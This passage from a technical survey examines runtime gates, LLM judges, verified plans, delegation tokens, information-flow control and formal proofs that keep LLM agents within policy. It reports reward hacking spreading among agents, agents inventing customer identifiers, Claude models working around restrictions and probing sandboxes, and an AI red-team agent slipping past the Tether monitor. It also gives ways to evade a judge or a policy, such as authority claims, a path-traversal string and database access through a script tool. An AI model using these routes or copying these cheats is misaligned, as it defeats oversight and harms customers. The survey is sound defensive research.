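The perfect compliance is expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C only allows calls that keep the trace within the rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so it does not cover the case of the colleague in the shop. Some rules require the customer's approval, which the trace records through an added tool called `action_confirmed`. The agent appears to call this tool itself, in which case it could record an approval that the customer never gave.

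The study does not count false refusals separately. Every refusal follows the rules as written, but those rules may be stricter than the company intended. The completion figures suggest that false refusals did little harm. The delay is more noticeable. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a gate and 409 with AgentSpec.

### A second model as judge

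Both systems need formal rules. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) instead uses a second language model to judge each tool call. This judge is part of the Layered Governance Architecture, which also includes a sandbox, access tokens for messages between agents, and a log that agents cannot alter. Before a tool runs, the framework sends the judge the original task and the proposed call. The judge replies "ALLOW" or "BLOCK" with a one-sentence reason.

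Ge tested five judges on 1,081 synthetic tool calls in Chinese and English. The judges refused 93% to 98.5% of the calls that resulted from planted instructions or poisoned documents. They also refused 3% to 38% of harmless calls, depending on the model and language. The median delay was 0.5 to 2.2 seconds per call. In a trial of the whole architecture on 100 calls, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system refused 96% of malicious calls and 16% of harmless ones, and the median delay was about one second.

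False refusals, like a probe's false alarms, accumulate over a run. GPT-4o-mini refused 12.3% of the harmless calls in English. If its errors are independent, it has a 73% chance of refusing at least one of ten such calls. Ge suggests sending only risky calls to the judge, and also tests a pair of judges that refuses a call only if both object. The pair cut false refusals in English to 6.7%, but it increased the delay to three seconds and caught slightly fewer attacks.

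The test attacks were not written to deceive a judge. When Ge wrote 30 calls for that purpose, GPT-4o-mini stopped half of them and two other judges stopped 63%. Calls that claimed special authority were the hardest to catch. Newer models may do better, though attackers can also use them.

The judge is unsuited to catching the telecom breach because it checks whether a call fits the task and has no access to the company's policy or the history of the run. The customer asked for the line back and the agent proposed to restore it, so the call fits the task.

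| System | What decides | Test results | False refusals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Trigger-and-check rules | Stopped over 90% of unsafe code and all hazardous robot actions | About 4% of flagged robot actions, with rules written by o1 | Milliseconds per check |
| Agent-C | A solver applied to formal rules | No rule broken in retail or airline tasks | Not counted separately | 147 seconds per task with Qwen3-32B |
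| Layered Governance Architecture | A second language model | Refused 93–98.5% of injected or poisoned calls | 3–38% of harmless calls | 0.5–2.2 seconds per call |

### Safe success

A gate that refuses every call also stops every bad one, so the share of bad calls a gate stops is little evidence that the agent is still useful. In Huang's replay, a gate rejected all 30 forbidden restorations, but this does not establish usefulness either, because a recording cannot show what the agent would have done next.

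Safe success measures both things at once. A run counts only if the agent completed the task correctly and broke no rule. For n runs, let $r_i$ be 1 if run i completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule in it. The safe success rate is then

$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(1 - v_i)$

The telecom run with the wrongful restoration got full marks from the benchmark, so it is an unsafe success ($r = 1$ and $v = 1$) and adds nothing to this rate.

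*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study gates on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The study tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the gated versions, the same model served as planner, actor and verifier. The verifier could reject a call up to three times, after which the framework ran the last proposal anyway.

The result that gave the paper its name is that the gate blocked 94% of unsafe proposals, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended in safe success. It is easy to conclude that gates ruin an agent's work, but the comparison with ungated agents does not support this:

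| Model and domain | Success, no gate | Safe success, no gate | Success, gate with policy rules | Safe success, gate with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without a gate, and adding one raised it slightly, if at all. The gated agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the ungated ones.

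The 94% figure comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and it counts proposals rather than runs. It is also hard to reconcile with the audit of the same model's retail runs, which found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of them. In one ungated run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this. The rule that lets a call through after three rejections cannot explain the discrepancy, because it took effect in only 28 of the 1,980 gated runs. More likely, the verifier blocked most of the violations it detected but did not detect invented identifiers.

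Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a refusal. That may have happened in some runs, but a gate that misses the most common violation would produce the same result. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low and note that nobody has replicated it.

Sah and colleagues propose a stricter gate that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This requirement resembles the rule that a payee must already appear in the account data, and ordinary code can check it. It would need an exception for details the customer provides, such as an email address.

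They also found that agents recovered poorly from interventions, with between 6% and 26% of runs succeeding after a rejection or a tool error. However, these models often failed even without either. Runs with neither succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only a rejection.

The results for Agent-C suggest that the problem lies with the gate and models in the verifier-tax study rather than with gates in general. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's safe success in retail from 11% to 42%, even though Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model in the verifier-tax study. The two studies checked different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

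### A verified plan as a way forward

An agent whose call has been refused needs a permitted alternative. Soteria, introduced in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent a plan that a program has already checked against the rules.

For the telecom request, the plan might begin by looking up the line. If the contract has ended, the agent transfers the request to a human colleague. Otherwise, the agent collects payment for any overdue bills and then restores the line. A language model writes the plan, largely from ready-made parts for standard procedures. Before the agent calls any tool, a verifier checks that every call in the plan has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it follows the rules. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. If the plan still fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified version.

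The agent does not have to follow the plan, so a gate also checks every call the agent makes. When the gate refuses a call, the agent can see which steps remain open. The plan also helps with duties, because the verifier can require every completed path to include the diagnostic. If the agent departs from the plan and skips the diagnostic, Soteria can detect this only at the end.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. No agent broke a rule. Safe success averaged 46.9% across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 27.5% for the best baseline for each combination, a reported 1.7-fold improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88% on airline tasks and 90% on retail tasks, compared with 56% and 46.5% for its best baselines.

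The baselines were an agent without a gate, AgentSpec, Agent Behavioral Contracts (a gate), and NeMo Guardrails (which uses a language model as the judge). They did not include Agent-C, the closest competitor, which also reports perfect compliance. The factor of 1.7 therefore does not show that a verified plan is better than a strong gate alone.

Soteria's lead over AgentSpec is also uncertain for at least one model. In the main test on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini reached 60% with Soteria and 50% with AgentSpec. When He and colleagues repeated the test five times, with three planning retries instead of eight, the averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

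"No violations" means that the agent broke none of 98 rules, which a language model drafted and the researchers corrected in a process that took a few hours per benchmark. The gate enforces the same rules that determine the score, so a breach that the rules do not cover cannot lower the score. The rules cover matters such as the order of tool calls, matching identifiers and spending limits, but none requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. Sah and colleagues count a change made without confirmation as a violation. One rule allows compensation of either $100 per passenger, the amount for a cancelled flight, or $50, the amount for a delay, without checking which happened, so an agent that paid the higher amount for a delay would comply. He and colleagues did not test the telecom domain.

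Some of Soteria's gain has little to do with safety. Without a gate, Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed for a retail request and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. With Soteria, the plan told it which change to make and when. But Soteria made Opus less useful on Toolathlon, where it completed 18.6% of tasks, compared with 30.2% without a gate if violations are ignored. The ungated agent achieved safe success in only 11.6% of tasks.

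Planning also costs money because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. The gate added almost no delay, but planning took Opus a median of 2.7 seconds per turn.

### When the agent looks for another route

Blocking an action can also prompt an agent to look for a workaround. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

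This behaviour makes it more important that every relevant call goes through the gate. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is much more likely to find another route, such as the tariff tool that also reactivates lines, than one that stops. The message explaining the refusal may also help the agent find it.

One response is to end the run at the agent's first serious attempt to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This prevents the agent from trying another route, but a false alarm also ends the whole task.

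Most refusals in customer service do not call for ending the run. A telecom agent that proposes to restore a line after a payment has probably misread the policy, and it can still transfer the customer to a colleague. Ending the run makes more sense if the agent responds to the refusal by trying to restore the line with a different tool.

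## Communication and delegation between agents

In the earlier example, the phone company's billing agent tells the service agent that all bills for a line are paid and that the line may be restored. Four things about this message matter: who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether the sender had the authority to permit restoring the line, and whether the service agent understands it as the billing agent meant it.

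### What a signature covers

A digital signature lets the receiver check both who sent a message and whether it has been altered. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message and signs it with a secret key. The receiver's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. An attacker could still resend a genuine message from last month about a different bill, so *Beyond Message Passing* recommends adding sequence numbers and one-time values so that the receiver can detect repeated messages.

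Authority needs a separate check because the company may allow the billing agent to report payments but not to lift suspensions. A signed permission can list what the billing agent may do, and ordinary code can compare the request with the list. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for agents from different developers, does not fully specify such permissions. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0.1 explicitly leaves undefined what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

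Signatures and format checks can't establish what a message means. A format check can require a valid line number, but it can't determine whether "paid" means that the money has arrived or that the customer has promised to send it. *Beyond Message Passing* gives the example of "Book a flight to Springfield", which a human travel agent would answer by asking which Springfield. Most of the 18 protocols it surveys deliver and parse such a message reliably but have little built-in support for asking for clarification.

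| Property | What can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Signature and a trusted list of keys | Whether someone stole the key or manipulated the sender |
| Alteration | The same signature | Whether the message was true when the sender signed it |
| Authority | Signed permission, compared with the request | Whether the permission was too broad |
| Meaning | Format checks, in part | Whether both agents use the words in the same way |

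### A leak that breaks no agent's rules

Suppose the company has an account agent, which may read private customer files but not contact anyone outside the company, and a mail agent, which may send email but not open customer files. An outside technician asks for background on a fault. The mail agent passes the question to the account agent, which opens the customer's file and replies with a summary that mentions three missed payments. The mail agent then emails the summary to the technician.

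The account agent sent nothing outside the company and the mail agent opened no file, so a monitor on either agent reports no violation. To catch the leak, the company needs a rule about both agents:

$G\ \forall x\ \forall f\ ((SendOut(x) \wedge Private(f)) \Rightarrow \neg From(x,f))$

Under this rule, no message x that leaves the company may contain information from a private file f. A monitor can check the rule only on a joint trace, which combines the events of both agents in order and records how information passed between them.

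| Event | What the joint trace has to record |
|---|---|
| Account agent opens the file | The file's identity and a label marking it as private |
| Account agent sends the summary | The message's identifier, sender, receiver and inherited label |
| Mail agent writes the email | Which messages and files influenced the text |
| Mail agent sends the email | The recipient, and whether the recipient is outside the company |

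The hard part is deciding when $From(x,f)$ is true. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that tracking copied text is not enough, because information can also pass through a language model when the model paraphrases it, lets it influence a decision, or stores it in memory that lasts into a later session. For example, if the mail agent tells the technician to ask for payment in advance, it has passed on information about the missed payments without mentioning them.

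*SafeFlow (2026)* keeps labels attached to information throughout a workflow and delays irreversible actions until a final check. In its example, a request to read a configuration file and email out a credential leaves a labelled path through the retrieval, rewriting and email steps, so the check blocks the email. However, a language model reconstructs part of the context for this check, so the result may vary.

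A stricter method labels everything an agent produces after reading private information as private. This catches paraphrases, but the label soon spreads to harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, since a strict policy might block those calls. With four sensitive calls per task, the share was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly.

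More direct links reduced the spread because fewer intermediate agents picked up the label. But if every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links to monitor and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so a usable system needs some way to remove labels safely. The simulation contained no language models, and it counted calls that a policy might block rather than lost work.

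### Limiting how much can pass

Another option is to limit the messages themselves. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent with network access but no access to the project. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent sends to the researcher, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information available to it. If the researcher can learn about S only through M, and M is always padded to k bytes, then

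$I(S;E \mid Z) \leq 8k \text{ bits}$

Here I measures how much E reveals about S to someone who already knows Z. The researcher can't reveal more about the source code than it received, however much it sends, and k bytes carry at most 8k bits. The bound also requires counting or ruling out every other channel, including the timing and number of messages and any shared files. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

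The bound is useful against bulk theft but does little to protect a short secret. A 100-byte limit allows 800 bits, while a 16-digit card number needs only about 53.

Even a complete record of private files can miss some leaks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts (2025)* tests cases in which no single agent can observe a sensitive fact, but someone who questions several agents can work it out. For example, one agent might reveal that a customer on a certain street has a medical priority line, and another that the street has only one customer. Both answers could come from files not labelled private. A rule to prevent this must cover combinations of facts, and *Agents That Know Too Much (2026)* finds that controls on individual steps address such combinations least.

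### A host agent and its subtasks

Many multi-agent systems have a host agent that divides a request among the other agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models this arrangement in two parts. The first describes the host agent, which interprets the user's request, looks up suitable agents and tools in a registry, builds a graph of subtasks, delegates them and combines the results. The second describes the lifecycle of each subtask. A subtask may wait for others to finish before it becomes ready, and it then starts and either completes or fails. If it fails, the host can retry it, choose another agent or record a permanent error.

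Allegrini and colleagues use temporal logic to specify 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the subtask lifecycle. One safety property is that no subtask starts until every subtask it depends on is complete. One progress property is that every user request eventually receives a response.

They did not check these properties on a real system. They based the models on protocol specifications and reference implementations, and in their case study they argue that particular properties would counter particular attacks. They leave for future work deriving models from a system's code, which would let a program look for violations. They also assume that the validation module, which decides which agents and tools the host may use, works correctly.

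Some of the properties seem to conflict when a subtask fails permanently. Suppose the host plans to look up a line and then restore it, but the lookup ends in a permanent error. One property prevents the restoration from starting because the lookup is not complete. Another forbids the host to respond until it has started every subtask, so the user never gets the response that the progress property requires. The host could avoid this by making a new plan, but the properties don't require it to. A model checker run on even a small example would probably find this conflict.

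The properties also permit the leak to the technician. The account agent and the mail agent can both pass validation and complete their subtasks in the right order, and none of the 30 properties tracks where information came from.

### Authority that narrows at each step

Delegation creates a further risk, which Allegrini and colleagues call privilege escalation: an agent without access to a tool asks another agent that has access to use it on its behalf. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, addresses this with delegation chains. Each agent acts under a signed token that lists its permitted actions. If $\sigma_i$ is the set of actions at step i, the rule is

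$\sigma_{i+1} \subseteq \sigma_i$

An agent can pass on only the permissions it holds. A trusted service, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, checks each request and signs a new token. Each token contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an action back to the person who started the chain.

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. The intake agent may read records and check eligibility, but it delegates only the reading of records to a second agent. When the second agent tries to send data outside, the service blocks the call because it is not on the agent's list of permitted calls. The agent then makes a permitted query but uses it to produce a demographic profile, and the service blocks the profile because the token allows only certain types of output.

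If someone withdraws the intake agent's permission, the second agent's permission must end too. *AgentCap (2026)* handles this by checking the chain of tokens from last to first, confirming that every signature is valid, that no token grants more than the one it came from, and that none has been revoked.

Narrowing does not prevent the leak to the technician, because a host agent that may both read files and send email can give one permission to the account agent and the other to the mail agent. Each agent then has fewer permissions than the host, as the rule requires. *Bounded Agents (2026)* identifies this gap in existing delegation mechanisms, which don't restrict combinations of permitted operations or account for what an agent has already done.

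Spending limits have a similar problem. If a customer has $50 of credit left, the host can allow two agents to spend up to $50 each, and together they could spend $100. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation (2026)* explains that narrowing alone cannot determine which agent may use the last of a shared allowance, so the system also needs a running balance.

The initial permissions may also be too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents (2026)* notes that cryptography can stop permissions from growing during delegation, but that the choice of initial permissions may depend on a model's judgement of what the task needs.

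### Comparing descriptions to check intent

SentinelAgent also tries to check whether each delegated subtask still serves the user's original goal. It uses a small language model to classify whether the subtask text follows from the goal text, contradicts it or does neither. With the original wording of the goal and subtask, the model wrongly flagged 18.0% of legitimate subtasks, often because it classified a change of topic as a contradiction. False positives fell to 2.0% after Patil put the goal into a sentence stating that the agent performs only tasks that support it, and the subtask into one stating what the agent was now doing.

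Without further training, the model detected only 1.7% of malicious subtasks. This fall in false positives is therefore not evidence that the comparison recognises bad intent, since a check that accepts everything has no false positives. Training on 190 examples of government delegation raised detection to 88.3%, but false positives rose to 12.3%. Patil removes these with a rule that overturns a contradiction if the description contains an ordinary work word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no word from a list of suspicious terms. An attacker could exploit this rule by choosing the right words. When Patil tested the intent check alone against carefully reworded attacks, it caught 13%.

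Some task descriptions do not reveal the task's purpose. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or the sale of personal data to insurers. Comparing the text of a description with a goal can show whether the description appears compatible with it, but can't verify the purpose behind the description or whether the agent will do what it describes.

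The main test of SentinelAgent used 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 harmless. The full system blocked every attack and no harmless action. However, the lists of permitted calls and output types achieved the same result without the intent check. Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges building each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. Further attacks, including 45 that used different strategies, also failed, but an outside group's benchmark would be stronger evidence.

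### Checking a combination before it runs

Developers can find some unsafe combinations by examining the design. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) represents a workflow as a graph of agents, the data each can change, the types of message they exchange and the conditions on each step. A program then checks the graph against twelve structural rules.

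In one of their examples, about disputes on Wikipedia, a ban that stops a user from writing on any page also stops the user from writing an appeal. The banning agent and the appeals process could each work as designed, and the fault would appear only when someone traced the path between them. For the phone company, this kind of check could find a fallback path that issues a refund without the required human approval.

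Flandre and colleagues tested their program on 48 workflows in which they had planted flaws and on 168 variants with the same logic but a different graph. They report that it reliably found violations, even when a variant split one agent's work between two. This is good evidence that the rules detect the planted types of flaw, but it doesn't show how many flaws the rules would find in workflows other people built.

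Commercial tools offer little help of this kind. Of the ten platforms that Flandre and colleagues compared, only LangGraph and CrewAI checked connections between agents in any way before deployment. No platform combined this with checks on message formats and expected behaviour.

A design check could flag the path from customer files through the account agent and the mail agent to an outside address. It would also flag harmless emails, because the mail agent needs some of the same information to write to the customer. The recipient of a particular email is known only at runtime. If the host agent chooses its collaborators during the run, the full graph does not exist beforehand either.

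### When cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a problem that permissions do not address. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting each agent once per round), Vaid gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing special code to pass this test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code anyway.

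Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so the faulty submission was also labelled "accepted".

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
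| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and held no example to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

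The network figures come from groups of 256 agents, each shown the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Neighbours worked on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, so the comparison between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that neighbours caused the cheating. The experiments that controlled the record are stronger evidence. In one, adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

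The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to customer service.

Authenticated messages would not have prevented the spread. The cheating code came from a teammate who was entitled to submit it, nobody had altered it, and the system had accepted it. A signature would have confirmed all of this. The agents also needed no permissions beyond their own to copy the cheat.

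Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The phone company could check a restoration against the contract rule before recording it as a successful case for other agents to consult. The company would also need to test agents together, since an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team.

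### When the other agent belongs to someone else

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed systems, whose agents are all under common control, from open ones, which combine agents from different developers. In a closed system, the company can collect a joint trace, attach labels and limit every agent's permissions. With reliable keys and a correct signing service, this layer can then support exact claims about who sent a message, whether it changed and whether authority grew along a delegation chain. It can also show that a recorded flow of information broke a joint rule. It can't establish that a message is true or that its receiver understood it.

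Suppose a customer's personal assistant, built by another company, contacts the billing agent to pay a bill. A2A treats the assistant as opaque. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the other agent receives a description of the assistant, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the assistant's tools, memory, model or plan.

Some evidence can still cross this boundary. *Provable Authority (2026)* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate ties the user's authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. The phone company can check that the mandate is genuine and covers the payment, but not whether the assistant understood what the customer wanted or whether it later passes the customer's account details to another agent.

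The company's joint trace covers only its own systems, so the company must decide what information to release before sending it. Its gate on the resume tool still works, because the gate checks the contract record regardless of whose agent requested the restoration.

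## Formal proofs about agent systems

A formal proof covers only what a person or program has described mathematically, and agent systems contain four different things one might describe.

### Four subjects for a proof

Suppose engineers want to prove that the telecom model, a neural network, never writes a resume call after it has received a record of an ended contract. The proof must cover every conversation, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Proofs about programs often cover infinitely many inputs by using the structure of the code. For example, if a line of code refuses a call when the end date has passed, a proof can treat all past dates as one case. The main obstacle with a trained network is that it consists of billions of learned numbers, with no such line for a proof to use.

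The other three subjects are a plan or workflow, a policy, and the agent framework. A workflow is a graph with a limited number of steps, so a program can check every route through it. A policy is a list of rules with exact meanings. The framework is ordinary software. No general method can decide whether every program behaves as intended, but engineers can write the framework in a way that makes its behavior provable.

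### A framework that is safe whatever the model does

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a property of the framework without assuming anything about the model's behaviour. They compare this approach to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop by gravity when active control fails.

The framework uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and declares the model as a procedure with no body. The only guarantee is that the procedure returns a value of the type "Action", so the proof has to succeed for every such value, however capable or hostile the model is. Programmers call this a havoc model. An Action is a structured command, such as "read this file" or "call this tool", and the framework lists the permitted types in advance.

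For the phone company, the types might be "look up a line", "resume a line" and "send a message". The model may return a command to resume line L1002 immediately after a record shows that its contract has ended. The framework then carries out the command or rejects it, and the proof concerns this step. Moon and Varshney call the outcome a boundary event, and a rejection is a boundary event with no effect.

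The proof needs an abstract and a concrete description of the framework. The abstract description contains only what the policy requires. In the telecom case, its state could be the same set E that the monitor kept, which contains the lines whose contracts have ended, and a resume command for a line in E would have no effect. The concrete description also includes messages, stored records and counters.

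Write one step of either system as

$s \xrightarrow{a/e} s'$

where the model chooses action a in state s, the framework produces event e, and the new state is s′. A policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ is true or false of each step. For the telecom rule, it is false exactly when e restores a line in E. With M for the abstract model and I for the concrete system, the theorem has two assumptions:

1. **Abstract safety.** Under any sequence of actions, every step of the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_M$.
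2. **Refinement.** The two systems start in corresponding states. From corresponding states, the abstract model can match any concrete step with a step that has the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding new state. If the abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$, the concrete step satisfies $\Pi_I$.

The conclusion is that $\Pi_I$ holds at every step of every run of the concrete system, whatever chose the actions.

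This holds because the abstract model can match any concrete run step by step. Matching one step leaves the two systems in corresponding states again, so the model can match the next. The result is an abstract run with the same actions. Abstract safety covers all sequences of actions, so every step of this abstract run satisfies the policy. By refinement, every concrete step does too.

In the telecom example, the states correspond when E contains exactly the lines whose stored records show a past end date. Suppose a programmer later makes the framework delete old records to save space. A line could then be in E without a stored record, so the states would no longer correspond and Dafny would reject the proof. A test suite would reveal this mistake only if one of its conversations was long enough to trigger a deletion.

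### The verification of PocketFlow

The argument is short, and similar ones are common in program verification. Most of the effort goes into showing that the two assumptions hold for a real program. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of steps. They verified the loop that moves from one step to the next and accepts four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

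Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning, including repairing proofs that Dafny rejected. In four runs on two small workflows, Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path.

A proof that Dafny accepts can still establish something worthless, so the pipeline includes three checks on the specification. The file must parse and have consistent types. The proof must fail when the pipeline removes most of its central condition, and also when a model inserts a plausible error in it. The model that writes the safety property does not receive the framework's code, because it might otherwise just describe what the code already does.

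One failure got past all three checks. The second workflow reads documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety property had fields only for files, tools and steps. In a comparison run where the language model had the code, it left the list of tool calls empty because the workflow made none of the kind in the template. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, which was true because there were none, but the proof did not cover document reads. When the model worked without the code, it represented document reads as tool calls, so the theorem applied to them. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline needs another check, for properties that hold only because a list is always empty.

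The proofs for PocketFlow do not cover larger frameworks such as LangChain, which remain future work. A framework with dozens of action types needs more proof cases, and PocketFlow provides little evidence of how hard those would be.

### The trusted base

The theorem applies to a running agent only if several unproved parts of the system are also correct, but these do not include the model, its prompt or its training.

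| Part of the trusted base | How it could fail in the telecom case |
|---|---|
| The policy | It refuses lines whose contracts ended before today, but the company also meant those ending today |
| The correspondence between states and events | It classifies a restoration as an event with no effect |
| The route from events to effects | A tool restores a line without producing the event |
| The code that turns the model's text into an Action | It runs a command hidden in the text while parsing it |
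| Dafny and its compiler | A bug in the compiler drops the date comparison from the final program |

The compiler matters because Moon and Varshney prove properties of a Dafny version of the loop and then compile that version into Python. The compiled code depends on Python itself, the operating system and the hardware, and the theorem does not rule out flaws in any of them. For example, for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026, a flaw called Copy Fail allowed programs on Linux to gain extra privileges. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox.

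They also argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable model may be better at finding gaps in the trusted base, so the protection could still weaken in practice.

The most demanding assumption, which any gate makes, is that every effect the agent can have passes through the verified interface. Suppose the phone company approves a tool that runs short Python scripts, so that the agent can calculate bills. The agent writes a script that connects directly to the database and switches line L1002 back on. The framework records a call to an approved tool, every step satisfies the policy and the theorem still holds. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework offers a general command line, its guarantee is no stronger than the command line. The company would have to block the scripts from accessing the database or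 replace the tool with a calculator.

PocketFlow's own policy may have a similar gap. The published theorem requires every recorded file path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the paths are plain text and no other code has simplified them, `/work/../private/customers.csv` passes because it starts with `/work`. To the operating system, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it would open a file outside the workspace.

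### Truthfulness and unfinished work

The provable properties are those that a program can decide from the action, the event and the state. For example, a proof can establish that an agent's message goes only to the account holder or is under 500 characters. Whether "Your contract runs until June" is true depends on what the words mean and on the contract, so Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation.

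A narrower interface can bring back a small part of this. If the agent may only choose the message "Your contract ends on [date]" and the framework fills in the date from the database, a proof can show that the date always matches the record. The agent could still mislead the customer by sending this message in answer to a different question.

A proof that assumes the model may return any action also cannot show that the agent will fulfil its duties, because the model could return a useless action every time. A gate that works by refusing calls cannot guarantee duties either.

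### Checking the effects of a command

A company whose agents need a command line cannot list every effect of their commands in advance. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) observes what a command does before its effects become permanent. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, open a file or send data. It holds outgoing network requests in a local proxy. It then translates the record into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks them against a policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether saves the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

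In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory into the report, and uploads the report again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the commands are identical, because copying a file also copies its sensitivity label. The label still reaches the report if the inventory passes through several temporary files first.

The policy is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write proofs of seven properties, each of which holds for allowed sequences of any length. One is that secret information never enters the agent's context, the text available to the model. The core of the argument is brief. Files have one of four labels, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let T be the highest label of anything in the agent's context,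 and σ(r) the label of file r. When the agent reads r, the label of the context becomes

$T' = \max(T, \sigma(r))$

The policy blocks a read if σ(r) is Secret, so if T is at most Sensitive before an allowed read, it is still at most Sensitive afterwards. Data from the network follows the same rule, and no other action changes T. Since T is at most Sensitive at the start and every action preserves this property, it always holds.

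This proof concerns abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy, the label on the new file is wrong and the policy lets the file through. This happened during development, when an AI agent tested the monitor by trying to get past it. Initially, 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file several names. The success rate fell to zero over three versions, with repairs to the code that interprets system calls, which is part of the trusted base. The tests covered only ten tasks.

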